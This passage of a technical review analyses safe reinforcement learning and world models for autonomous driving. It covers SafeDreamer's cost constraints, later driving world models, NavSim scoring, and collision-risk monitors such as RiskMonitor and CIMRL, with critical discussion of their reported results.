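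The threshold is 0.03 if the episode length in the formula counts simulator steps, and 0.12 if it counts decisions. The agent holds each action for four simulator steps, so it makes 250 decisions in an episode of 1,000 simulator steps. *SafeDreamer* does not specify which count it uses.

With either episode length, the test is much stricter than its limit of 2 suggests. A plan with one certain contact has a scaled cost of 67 if the episode length is 1,000, or 17 if it is 250, so the planner rejects it even if the robot has touched nothing so far. A limit of two contacts per episode would allow that contact at any point in the episode.

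Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2 instead of zero, mainly to allow for errors in the learned cost estimates. Even in a completely safe state, the cost decoder may predict a very small positive cost. With a limit of zero, every plan could then fail the test, and the planner would rank plans by cost alone and make no progress. For tasks that provide lists of measurements, the researchers calculated cost from the predicted measurements instead of using the decoder, and set the limit to zero.

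### Costs beyond the plan

At ten decisions a second, a 15-action plan covers 1.5 seconds, slightly less time than a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. A plan could therefore pass the safety test when braking can no longer prevent a crash. Holding each action for longer would make the plan cover more time, but the car would react less often.

OSRP-Lag addresses this by including the cost critic in the ranking. Among the sequences that pass the 15-step test, it ranks highest those with the largest value of

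predicted reward − λ × blended risk

It sets the multiplier λ with the PID controller from Stooke and colleagues. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms in the formula:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × rise in cost)

The excess is the last episode's cost minus the limit. The accumulated excess is a running total of the excess that can't fall below zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the previous episode, or zero if cost fell, so this term slows an increase in cost without resisting a decrease.

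SafeDreamer sets K_P to 0.1 and the other two gains to 0.01, and caps λ at 0.1. Suppose the cost limit is 2, the accumulated excess is zero, and an episode with a cost of 5 follows one with a cost of 0. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are then 0.3, 0.03 and 0.05. They add up to 0.38, so λ rises to its cap. If the next episode has no cost, the terms are −0.2, 0.01 and 0, and λ returns to zero. With these settings, λ mostly switches between zero and its cap.

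*SafeDreamer* states that its update follows Stooke and colleagues, but its printed algorithm accumulates rises in cost instead of excess cost, which is probably a misprint. A rise is never negative, so the printed total could never fall.

It isn't clear how much the controller helps. Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term greatly reduced swings in cost during training. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost was 13.7 with the PID multiplier and 16.7 with the ordinary one. The cost that 1% of episodes exceeded was 83 with PID and 64 with the ordinary multiplier. SafeDreamer's ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, don't compare the two multipliers.

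### Practising inside the model

Searching through thousands of action sequences before every action may take too long in a moving car. BSRP-Lag plans during training instead. Starting from each of a set of states drawn from stored experience, the actor chooses actions in the world model for 15 steps. The decoders and critics predict the rewards and costs, and training adjusts the actor to earn more reward at an acceptable cost.

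DreamerV3 trains its actor in the same way, but only for reward. BSRP-Lag adds a cost penalty called an augmented Lagrangian. Let Δ be the predicted cost minus the limit, and let μ be a number that sets the strength of the correction. The rule has two cases:

- If λ + μΔ is at least 0, the penalty is λΔ + (μ/2)Δ², and the new λ is λ + μΔ.
- Otherwise, the penalty is a constant, −λ²/(2μ), and the new λ is 0.

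With a limit of 2, a λ of 0.5 and a μ of 1 (its starting value in the published settings), a predicted cost of 5 gives a Δ of 3, a penalty of 6 and a new λ of 3.5. The squared term also makes the penalty steeper immediately, so each extra unit of cost at this point counts 3.5 times in the actor's training, where the ordinary Lagrangian would still use 0.5. This helps with the lag described earlier, and Stooke and colleagues note that a squared penalty damps swings in cost in a similar way to their proportional term.

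If the predicted cost is 1, then λ + μΔ is −0.5 and the second case applies. The penalty is then constant, so reducing the cost further does not improve the actor's objective, and the actor can be optimized for reward.

To get closer to zero cost, Huang and colleagues have BSRP-Lag compare its limit with the sum of the predicted costs over the 15 steps, rather than with their average as the planner does. For the same predictions, this makes the limit 15 times as strict, so a limit of 2 no longer corresponds to two unsafe steps per episode.

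After training, the actor chooses each action directly from the latent state. The encoder and memory still run, but the cost decoder and cost critic do not, so BSRP-Lag, unlike OSRP, does not check whether the chosen action is dangerous.

### Results on robot tasks

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot navigates by camera. They trained each method five times and compared the world-model methods after 2 million steps. BSRP-Lag earned about the same reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower cost.

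*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, which also trains an actor inside a world model with an augmented Lagrangian but accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong. LAMBDA keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights, draws five versions of the model, and uses the highest reward and the highest cost that any of them predicts. This makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, whereas ORAC is optimistic about both when it explores.

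LAMBDA trained on about 12 million predicted steps for each episode of 1,000 real steps. In the original tests, it was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks.

That limit was 25, but Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 for the comparison with SafeDreamer. This gave both methods the same target but tested LAMBDA under conditions it was not designed for. LAMBDA also uses an older version of Dreamer, and the researchers attribute some of its weaknesses to that version. They did not test LAMBDA's approach with DreamerV3's world model, so the 94.3% reduction may be due as much to the newer model as to SafeDreamer's handling of cost.

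SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, so comparing the two is more direct. On two of the tasks, reaching goals among hazards and pushing a box, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as DreamerV3 with almost no safety violations.

No version of SafeDreamer was best at everything. On PointButton1, OSRP got more reward than BSRP-Lag, possibly because it replans as the obstacles move. On the box-pushing task, the robot does best by wedging its head into a gap in the box and pushing. BSRP-Lag learned this strategy, but the two planners, OSRP and OSRP-Lag, had difficulty finding it. On the goal task with more obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP, as expected, since its ranking also includes the long-term cost.

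Another baseline planned with the real simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions contained no model error. An earlier version of *SafeDreamer* reports that this planner combined high reward with nearly zero cost on PointGoal1 but struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and lack of a cost critic. It also tried only 150 sequences per round, which may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a planner with accurate predictions can be unsafe if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

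As and colleagues found something similar with a learned model. They kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced its actor with a planner that rejects unsafe action sequences and has no critics. The planner did considerably worse, which they also attribute to short-sighted planning.

The ablations indicate that SafeDreamer's safety depends on the quality of its world model. When the researchers stopped training the model to reconstruct its observations, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. On a harder task, giving the model a larger code reduced cost further. Weighting unsafe steps more heavily when training the cost decoder also seemed to help, probably because such steps are rare in the data.

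Huang and colleagues suggest that better reconstruction makes the cost predictions more accurate. This is plausible, since the cost decoder can't predict a collision with an obstacle that the latent state leaves out. But the ablations show only the effect on the agent's reward and cost. Comparing predicted with actual costs would test the explanation directly.

The researchers also varied the cost limit. A lower limit brought the cost closer to zero, and on PointGoal1 it tended to reduce reward.

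### The driving tests

*SafeDreamer* reports driving tests in an appendix, all with BSRP-Lag. The table gives the average results.

| Test | Method | Task result | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | 100% arrived | 2.2 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with reward shaping | 72% arrived | 14.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | Return of 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | Return of 775.1 | 580.1 |
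| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | Return of 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | Return of 32.2 | 56.4 |

Only the MetaDrive test involves traffic. The car receives a first-person view and a list of measurements, and each step in which it collides or is off the road has a cost of 1. After 4 million training steps, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests on the same road, with the other vehicles starting from random positions. Huang and colleagues describe it stopping when traffic ahead was dense and moving on when the road cleared, so it seems to have learned to respond to other vehicles.

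But a cost of 2.2 means that the car spent an average of about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road, which is not close to zero. All ten drives reached the destination, including those with such incidents. The average could come from brief incidents in most drives or longer ones in a few, and the paper doesn't separate collisions from road departures.

The baseline, PPO with reward shaping, learns from a reward adjusted to encourage the desired behaviour. It has neither a world model nor a separate cost limit, so SafeDreamer's advantage could come from either. Testing DreamerV3 with the same reward would have shown the effect of the world model, and testing PPO-Lagrangian would have shown the effect of the limit, but the MetaDrive test includes neither algorithm. The test also covers only one road and ten drives, so it can't show how the policy would do elsewhere or how often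 it would have a rare crash.

In Car-Racing, the agent drives around a track that changes every episode, using an overhead image. SafeDreamer cut the cost from 580.1 to 0.04 and lost less than 2% of the return. However, the cost records steps in which a wheel skids, and there are no other vehicles. Skidding follows almost immediately from the car's speed and steering, so the agent doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. The test shows that SafeDreamer can learn smooth control, but provides little evidence about whether it can avoid collisions.

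FormulaOne is a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the agent drives to a goal on a racetrack while avoiding barriers and fences. The agent starts at one of seven checkpoints and observes a 64 × 64 image. SafeDreamer reduced the cost by 99%, but it also reduced the return by 21%. An average cost of 0.43 could mean one unsafe step in nearly half the episodes, or a contact lasting four steps in about one in ten.

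DreamerV3 is trained only to maximize reward in both racing tests, so its results are a useful baseline for how much cost an agent accumulates when it ignores cost. They don't show whether SafeDreamer is better than other methods with a cost limit.

### Dangers the cost figures miss

SafeDreamer starts training by collecting experience with random actions, and its cost decoder learns to recognise unsafe events from examples. Huang and colleagues say that SafeDreamer behaved safely from the beginning of training on the robot tasks. For MetaDrive, they report the trained policy's cost but not the cost incurred during its 4 million training steps.

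Safety during learning is an open question, according to As and colleagues. They suggest giving the agent a rule for which states are costly, so that it doesn't have to learn this by having accidents. SafeDreamer does something like this when it calculates cost from predicted measurements. Another approach is to learn from existing recordings first. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a vision-based robot policy that has already learned from a fixed dataset, and *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving agent on predictions from a DreamerV3 model that learned from recorded data.

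The horizon is also a problem for BSRP-Lag, because its rollouts last 15 steps too. Suppose the car is about to turn left and an oncoming car is 60 m away, travelling at 15 m/s. The other car will arrive in 4 seconds, but at ten decisions a second the rollout ends after 1.5 seconds. None of the predicted steps will contain the collision, so the actor can learn to avoid it only through the cost critic. The critic learns from costs that the same model predicts, so it will probably share the model's errors.

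Chance events cause a different problem for OSRP because, as published, it predicts only one future for each action sequence. If the oncoming driver speeds up in 1 of 20 possible futures, about 475 of the 500 sequences will be tested with a driver who doesn't speed up. A dangerous turn can then pass the safety test because its one predicted future happened to go well. Predicting several futures for each sequence would help but would take more computation. SafeDreamer also limits average cost and, unlike ORAC, does not focus on the worst outcomes.

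The model can also miss a hazard altogether. In a 64 × 64 image with a 90-degree field of view, a car 1.8 m wide and 50 m away is about one pixel wide. A decoder that omits only that car gets roughly 1 pixel in 4,096 wrong, so the observation error does little to train the model to represent the car. The cost error helps only if such cars have led to collisions in the training data.

A learned model also fills in what the camera hasn't shown. Huang and colleagues gave their model 25 frames and had it predict the next 45 from the planned actions. In one pushing task, the predicted images included crates that had not yet come into view. At a junction, a model could similarly fill in an empty lane behind a parked van.

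Comparing the predictions of several models could at least reveal some of these errors. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a group of neural networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and accounts for that uncertainty when planning. SafeDreamer has only one world model, so it can't make this comparison. In tests by As and colleagues, LAMBDA learned safer and better-performing policies with its optimistic and pessimistic estimates than when it averaged the predictions of its five models. SafeDreamer doesn't use such estimates and still achieved lower costs than LAMBDA, but its tests don't show whether adding them would make it even safer.

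## What have later driving world models added?

Since SafeDreamer, researchers have built driving world models that get their risk signal in other ways, and some use no reinforcement learning. *VLM-SAFE* uses safety scores from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. *Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) returns to a collision penalty in the reward. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on scores from NavSim, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) predicts the consequences of candidate plans and picks the plan with the best score.

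In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next.

| System | Source of the risk signal | What learns from it | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SAFE | Vision-language model, plus a cost from the simulator | A policy, by reinforcement learning on recorded drives | Closed-loop, in CARLA |
| Dreamer-SAC | Collision penalty in the reward | A policy, by reinforcement learning on real and imagined driving | Closed-loop, in MetaDrive |
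| DreamerAD | NavSim's simulator | A reward model, which then trains a policy by reinforcement learning | NavSim, where traffic does not react |
| SafeDrive | Labelled collisions and road departures | Networks that score plans, without reinforcement learning | NavSim, and closed-loop in CARLA |

### Safety scores from a vision-language model

A plain collision cost is 0 until impact, but a camera often shows danger earlier, such as brake lights ahead or a pedestrian near the kerb. VLM-SAFE turns these cues into a training signal. Before training, a vision-language model receives front-camera images and the car's speed from a set of simulated drives, and scores the safety of each moment from 0 to 1. Its instructions give reference scores of 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.7 for typical city traffic, 0.5 for brake lights ahead, and 0.1 or less for an imminent crash.

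A DreamerV3 world model then learns to predict the score along with reward and cost, so the car doesn't need the vision-language model while driving.

The policy learns from recorded actions, and each action's influence on training depends on

weight = (ε + (1 − ε) × safety score) × exp(β × advantage)

The advantage is how much more reward the critics estimate for this action than is usual in the same state. β controls the effect of the advantage, and ε is the small minimum value of the first factor. With ε = 0.1 (an invented value), the first factor is 0.91 for a safety score of 0.9 and 0.28 for a score of 0.2, so an action with the same advantage counts about a third as much in the more dangerous scene.

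VLM-SAFE gives every action in a scene the same safety score, so the policy can't learn from the score that braking is safer than accelerating. It has to learn that through a separate cost and a Lagrange multiplier. Dangerous scenes also get less weight, so the policy learns less from recorded actions that handled the danger well.

The safety scores are least reliable around actual collisions. When the simulator's cost was above 0.9, which usually meant a collision was imminent or had happened, the score sometimes stayed high. The researchers suggest that the vision-language model is poor at recognising simulated accidents. The recorded agents also drove well, so the few collisions in the data were often unusual, such as another car hitting them from behind, out of the front camera's view.

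To correct this, the researchers cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost is above 0.9. But 0.4 is also the reference score for a yellow light, so a collision can get the same label as a routine stop. The correction also needs the simulator to provide a reliable measure of danger, and recordings from real roads would not include one.

The table compares the policy's arrival rate on six types of driving task in CARLA with those of DreamerV3 and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for learning from recorded data. The last three columns show the average cost per drive for DreamerV3 alone, with a cost limit, and with both the limit and the safety scores (the full VLM-SAFE).

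| Task | CQL arrived | DreamerV3 arrived | VLM-SAFE arrived | Cost: DreamerV3 | Cost: with limit | Cost: with limit and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 59% | 19% | 20% | 22.15 | 21.59 | 18.75 |
| Lane merge | 8% | 10% | 26% | 2.53 | 2.64 | 2.48 |
| Left turn | 51% | 51% | 52% | 1.74 | 3.81 | 1.76 |
| Right turn | 60% | 20% | 19% | 2.71 | 3.67 | 2.78 |
| Roundabout | 8% | 10% | 8% | 5.77 | 4.09 | 3.65 |
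| Longer navigation | 0% | 0% | 1% | 51.62 | 46.39 | 42.12 |

Adding the safety scores reduced the cost in all six tasks. On left and right turns, however, this only reversed the increase that came with the cost limit, leaving costs about the same as DreamerV3's. On right turns, CQL arrived three times as often as VLM-SAFE and had a lower cost, at 2.00.

These costs combine collision risk, time to collision, closeness to other objects and lane departure, so they partly measure danger before contact and are not collision counts. They also add up over a drive, so a car that fails early has less time to accumulate them.

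### Dreamer-SAC on unfamiliar roads

SafeDreamer's MetaDrive result comes from ten drives on a single road. Li and colleagues trained Dreamer-SAC on ten curved-highway scenarios and tested it on 50 others. They also tested it on a road network about three times as long as the training network, using new random seeds.

Dreamer-SAC has no separate cost or cost limit. A collision or road departure deducts 40 points and ends the drive, arrival adds 10, and progress earns about 1 point per metre. A crash therefore cancels the reward from about 40 metres of progress and forfeits any reward the car would have earned later.

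Dreamer-SAC trains its policy on five imagined steps for every real one, whereas DreamerV3 trains only on imagined driving. The table shows the results of 50 drives on the longer roads. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and average distances.

| Method | Average distance | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Drives ending in a collision | Drives ending off the road |
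|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-SAC | 320.8 m | 1.56 | 1.37 | 25 | 22 |
| DreamerV3 | 215.5 m | 2.88 | 1.76 | 31 | 19 |
| SAC | 95.0 m | 1.68 | 8.85 | 8 | 42 |
| PPO | 129.1 m | 3.72 | 4.03 | 24 | 26 |

Every baseline drive ended in a collision or off the road, and so did 47 of Dreamer-SAC's 50 drives. Dreamer-SAC did better than the baselines mainly by driving further before it failed. SAC had almost as few collisions per kilometre as Dreamer-SAC, but it usually left the road before it had much chance to hit anything.

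SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten of its drives, but this doesn't show that it is better than Dreamer-SAC, because the two were trained and tested differently. SafeDreamer trained for 4 million steps and Dreamer-SAC for 40,000 decisions. Dreamer-SAC's drives ended at the first incident, while SafeDreamer's could continue. The two tests used different roads and traffic.

Dreamer-SAC's evaluation is a better test of whether a policy can handle roads it didn't train on. Running SafeDreamer on the same roads would show how much a cost limit helps there. The published comparisons for Dreamer-SAC and VLM-SAFE both include DreamerV3 but not SafeDreamer.

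### What NavSim measures

NavSim gives a driving system sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, and the system must plan the next four seconds. NavSim then simulates the car following that plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Yang and colleagues call this a closed-loop test, while Kim and colleagues call it open-loop. Open-loop is the better description of the standard test, because the system plans only once and the other road users never react to it.

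The current version of NavSim uses the extended predictive driver model score (EPDMS). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, give the formula, which in words is

EPDMS = (collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights) × weighted average of the other five scores

The four multiplied scores measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. The averaged scores measure time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. A higher score is better for all nine, and papers usually report them out of 100.

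Only two of the nine scores directly concern collisions. A plan with a collision score of 0 also gets an EPDMS of 0, whatever its other scores are. But most systems have collision scores of 97 or more, so large differences in average EPDMS usually come from other scores.

DreamerAD has an EPDMS of 87.7 and a collision score of 98.0. Four of the ten systems that Yang and colleagues compare it with have higher collision scores, but all four have a lower EPDMS. One of them has a collision score of 98.7 and an EPDMS of 84.1.

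Zhang and colleagues' own system, NegWAM, shows that a method designed for safety can raise EPDMS without reducing collisions. Its base model learns by imitating human driving, and further training steers it away from paths close to the human's that have an EPDMS of 0. The further training raised EPDMS from 92.2 to 93.3 on the standard test, but the collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.1. Most of the gain probably came from the drivable-area score, which rose from 96.7 to 98.4.

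In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, NegWAM's overall driving score was 30.6, compared with 27.2 for DriveWAM, an earlier system with the same type of world model. All of the improvement was in the easy scenarios. In the extreme scenarios, NegWAM scored 10.8, lower than DriveWAM's 12.6.

### Reinforcement learning from NavSim's scores

DreamerAD builds on Epona, a world model that generates future video and plans the car's path. Epona normally refines each future frame in 100 steps, which takes about 2 seconds. This is too slow for reinforcement learning, so Yang and colleagues trained a version that needs one step and takes 0.03 seconds.

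They then trained a reward model on up to 256 possible paths per scene. NavSim's simulator scores each path on eight measures, including collisions, at half-second intervals over four seconds. The reward model learns to predict these scores from the world model's latent states, so it doesn't need to generate a visible image.

Finally, Yang and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). This method samples a group of paths for the same scene and makes the policy more likely to choose those that score above the group's average. As in EPDMS, the reward multiplies the safety scores, so progress can't make up for a predicted collision.

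Reinforcement learning raised Epona's EPDMS from 85.1 to 87.7 and its collision score from 97.1 to 98.0, about a third of the way to a perfect score. Its progress score fell from 88.6 to 87.8, which Yang and colleagues describe as a deliberate trade-off for safety.

The test used different scenes from training, but NavSim's rules determined the scores in both. If those rules don't account for a danger, the training scores won't teach the policy to avoid it, and the test won't reveal the problem. A closed-loop test in another simulator would provide more independent evidence.

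### Using predicted futures to choose a plan

SafeDrive starts with 256 typical paths and keeps the 128 that score best on an initial check. For each one, it predicts how nearby road users would move if the car followed it. It then estimates the probability of avoiding each road user at each of eight half-second steps, and multiplies these probabilities together. The final choice also depends on road boundaries, progress and comfort.

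Multiplying the probabilities treats the time steps as independent, so it can overstate the risk by counting the same collision more than once. This error matters less for ranking plans than for a monitor with a fixed risk threshold, but it could still put two plans in the wrong order.

On NavSim, SafeDrive had 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%. At four seconds per scene, that is one collision in about 13 minutes of planned driving. NavSim excludes easy scenes, so this isn't an estimate of the crash rate on ordinary roads.

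Kim and colleagues also tested parts of SafeDrive separately. Without a world model, SafeDrive had a collision score of 99.0. With a different world model, which predicted a grid map of the scene and had no safety scoring, it scored 98.8. With its own world model, it scored 99.2 when it judged each plan as a whole, and 99.5 when it also checked each road user and moment. The differences are small, but they suggest that predicting the future helps only if the system also checks that future for collisions.

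The closed-loop results are much weaker. SafeDrive succeeded on 42.4% of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. The best of the eight other systems in the comparison succeeded on 35.0%. The main results don't separate collisions from other causes of failure.

Predicted futures can also make a car less hesitant. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model by imitation to follow spoken-style instructions such as "turn left". The model first decides whether to follow the instruction, follow it cautiously or override it. A world model informs this decision by predicting what would happen if the car obeyed.

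Xie and colleagues tested the system in CARLA on 150 routes with unsafe instructions. It had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of a competing system. The world model contributed little to this difference, since the system had 40 collisions without it. The world model mainly helped on routes without traffic, where the car should always obey. It raised the share of instructions the car followed correctly on those routes from 60% to 83%.

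### How prediction errors grow

Any world model that predicts several steps ahead uses each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose each step increases the existing error in an oncoming car's predicted position by 20% and adds another 0.1 m. The error would be 0.74 m after five steps and 7.2 m after 15, the length of SafeDreamer's rollouts. An error that large could make the model predict a safe gap where there would be a collision.

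Li and colleagues measured this effect in Dreamer-SAC. They gave the world model the starting states and actions from 512 recorded sequences and compared its predictions with what had happened. The average error in predicted reward rose from 0.855 points at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. With a crash penalty of 40, missing a crash or predicting one that didn't happen in about 1 of 11 sequences would be enough to cause an average error that large.

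Longer rollouts also give the policy more to learn from, so the best length is a compromise. With no imagined steps, the car learned to stand still and had an average return of −2.6. The average return rose to 371.4 with five steps but fell to 285.6 with 20. The critics predicted the highest returns with 20 steps, so they were overestimating them.

Training can make these errors more dangerous because it favours any action that earns a high reward in the model. If the model wrongly predicts a safe gap for an unusual left turn, the policy can learn to repeat that turn for its high imagined reward. Real experience corrects the mistake only if the car tries the turn and the model learns from the result.

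Li and colleagues suspect that this happened to DreamerV3, which trains its policy only on imagined driving. On the longer roads, it drove faster than Dreamer-SAC (an average of 39.7 km/h versus 25.5 km/h) and had more collisions. Their explanation is plausible, but their error analysis found that the world model predicted large penalties too often, which should make a policy more cautious. Comparing DreamerV3's predicted crashes with its real ones would help test the explanation.

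Yang and colleagues try to prevent such exploitation by limiting which paths DreamerAD can explore. The world model learned from competent human driving, so its predictions may be unrealistic for very different paths. The reward model therefore trains only on paths that end within 5 m sideways and 10 m lengthwise of the human's, with a heading within 20 degrees. During reinforcement learning, the policy samples from a set of smooth, realistic paths. An alternative sampling method that produced jerky paths lowered EPDMS from 87.7 to 86.6. The restriction probably helps, but the reward model trains on few emergencies that call for a hard swerve as a result.

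AD-R1, which Xie and colleagues describe, addresses overoptimism more directly by adding artificial examples of dangerous outcomes to the world model's training.

Predictions can be useful despite their errors. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hazards from their world model's states and tested it on 5,095 clips that began without a hazard. The classifier rated a hazardous moment as riskier than a harmless one 63% of the time using the first frame alone, 70% using the world model's prediction for 2.5 seconds ahead, and 77% using the real images from 2.5 seconds ahead. The prediction therefore provided about half of the improvement that the real images did.

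The benefit was smaller in *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026), which gives a planner a map of current and future risks. With the true risks, the planner's score on an earlier version of NavSim's measure rose from 0.9367 to 0.9506. With predicted risks, it rose only to 0.9400, about a quarter of that gain. The main remaining limitation, according to the paper, is forecasting moving hazards over several steps.

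## Can a monitor correct the policy while the car is driving?

A monitor or a formal shield can override a policy while the car is driving. A monitor estimates the probability of a collision, usually with a neural network, and triggers a response such as braking when the estimate passes a threshold. The reliability of this estimate depends on the monitor's training data. A formal shield uses a mathematical model of how vehicles can move to check whether an action could lead to a collision, and replaces the action if it could. This check is reliable only if the model's assumptions hold.

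Both kinds of safeguard have prevented many crashes in simulation, but it is less clear how often they would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary road.

### Reading risk from inside a planner

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced RiskMonitor, a small network attached to two existing end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Both planners learn by imitating recorded human driving, with an extra training penalty for plans that pass too close to other road users, and neither uses reinforcement learning. A similar monitor might work on a reinforcement learning policy, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

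A monitor that compared the UniAD planner's path with its own predictions of where other road users would go worked barely better than guessing. The planner sometimes misplaced a vehicle or predicted that it would drive the wrong way, and either error could cause a false alarm.

RiskMonitor instead uses the planner's tokens, which are the lists of numbers the planner calculates just before it produces its outputs. A plan token encodes the car's intended path, and motion tokens encode the likely movements of each road user. An attention mechanism combines the plan token with the motion tokens, and a final layer turns the result into a probability.

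The training labels come from the planner's own collision penalty. This penalty is positive when the planned path comes within a set distance of another road user's recorded path, here 1 metre, so a "collision" in these labels can be a near miss. The size of the penalty depends on how much the outlines overlap, not on speed, so it doesn't measure how bad a crash would be. Xiong and colleagues therefore kept only whether the penalty was positive, which turns risk estimation into a yes-or-no classification.

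The first test of RiskMonitor used nuScenes, a set of recorded real drives, so the car never carried out the plan. About 8% of UniAD's plans and 6% of VAD's had a positive label. With the threshold set to catch half of these, 31% of the alarms were correct for UniAD and 46% for VAD. With a simpler network that used only the plan token, the figures were 29% and 21%, so the motion tokens helped a lot with VAD but very little with UniAD.

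### What the 66.5% improvement measures

The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic camera images of staged emergencies in which the car meets a stationary obstacle, an oncoming vehicle or a vehicle crossing from the side. Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to UniAD and made the car brake as hard as possible whenever the predicted risk passed a threshold. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

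| Scenario | UniAD | UniAD with path correction | Simple braking rule | UniAD with RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 87.8% | 34.8% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Frontal | 98.4% | 92.4% | 100% | 53.0% |
| Side | 79.6% | 78.8% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Average | 88.6% | 68.7% | 69.9% | 23.0% |

The 66.5% is a relative reduction in the average collision rate, from 68.7% with a version of UniAD that already adjusts its path to avoid predicted collisions, to 23.0% with RiskMonitor. Compared with plain UniAD, the reduction is 74%. The averages give each type of staged emergency equal weight, and neither reduction is an estimate of how many crashes the monitor would prevent on the road.

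The simple braking rule stops the car when UniAD detects something in a corridor straight ahead. With stationary obstacles, it did almost as well as RiskMonitor, so RiskMonitor's advantage comes from vehicles that approach from the side or head-on.

Every scenario in this test is an emergency, so the test hardly penalises unnecessary braking. A car that stopped at the start of each run would probably never reach the stationary obstacle. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the monitor would have stopped the car in ordinary traffic.

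The monitor also scored almost perfectly when its training and test data came from the same street sequences, and much lower when they didn't. The classification tests used different sequences for training and testing, but the paper does not specify whether the braking test did.

RiskMonitor can also inherit the planner's mistakes. In one run UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead. The motion tokens contained no information about the bus, so RiskMonitor predicted no collision and the car crashed. A monitor with its own sensors or detection network might have detected the bus, but it would need more computing power.

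### Choosing another path instead of braking

RiskMonitor can only respond by braking. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the self-driving company Nuro that can choose a safer path instead. The system combines a planner trained by imitation with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

At each decision, the imitation planner proposes several paths. A cost critic, which Nuro calls a risk critic, predicts the cost of each one. The program removes every path whose predicted cost is above a threshold, and the policy chooses among the rest. If no paths remain, a separate recovery policy that Nuro trained only to reduce risk takes over.

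Suppose the car is waiting to turn left and the risk threshold is 0.1. The critic estimates a risk of 0.01 for waiting, 0.04 for creeping forward and 0.30 for turning now. The program removes "turn now" from the options, and the policy will probably creep forward because that makes more progress than waiting.

Booher and colleagues add in a blog post for the company that the critic can score several kinds of risk separately, such as hitting a vehicle and leaving the road, and that a path must score acceptably on each one.

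A hard threshold can make a car drive erratically. With a threshold of 0.1, a path whose estimated risk alternates between 0.09 and 0.11 is repeatedly added to and removed from the list of allowed paths. Booher and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing a path's predicted reward by a number that grows with its risk, so risky paths score lower even before they reach the threshold.

All the published results are Nuro's own. The table shows its tests in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded drives.

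| Method | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation planner alone | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| SAC | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| CIMRL | 16.8% | 21.7% |

CIMRL collided much less often than the imitation planner but left the road about 50% more often. Booher and colleagues attribute the road departures to the imitation planner, whose proposed paths drift as small heading errors build up. SAC, which has no risk filter, collided almost as rarely as CIMRL, so most of the reduction in collisions may come from reinforcement learning in simulation rather than from the filter.

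Nuro also ran 30,000 difficult scenes in its own simulator. The results appear to be scaled so that imitation alone scores 100. CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. Adding paths from a rule-based planner cut the stuck score to 17 but raised the collision score to 88. The other road users followed their recorded paths and could not react, so some collisions may have been unavoidable once the car departed from the recording.

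Booher and colleagues also report that CIMRL has driven on public roads. They describe it clearing a T-junction without getting stuck and creeping forward when cross traffic doesn't stop, but they give no mileage or collision figures.

### A language model as collision predictor

*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a collision predictor mostly during training. Its agent learns to drive on a simulated four-lane highway. To explore, the agent often takes an action suggested by a large language model, such as changing lanes or slowing down, rather than a random one. A smaller language model with 0.6 billion parameters then estimates how likely that action is to cause a collision. If the estimate is above a threshold, fixed rules take over, for example by braking or keeping the car in its lane.

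Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the predictor on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 from safe moments. This balance helps the model learn to recognize danger, but it may also make the model overestimate the risk in real traffic, where almost every moment is safe.

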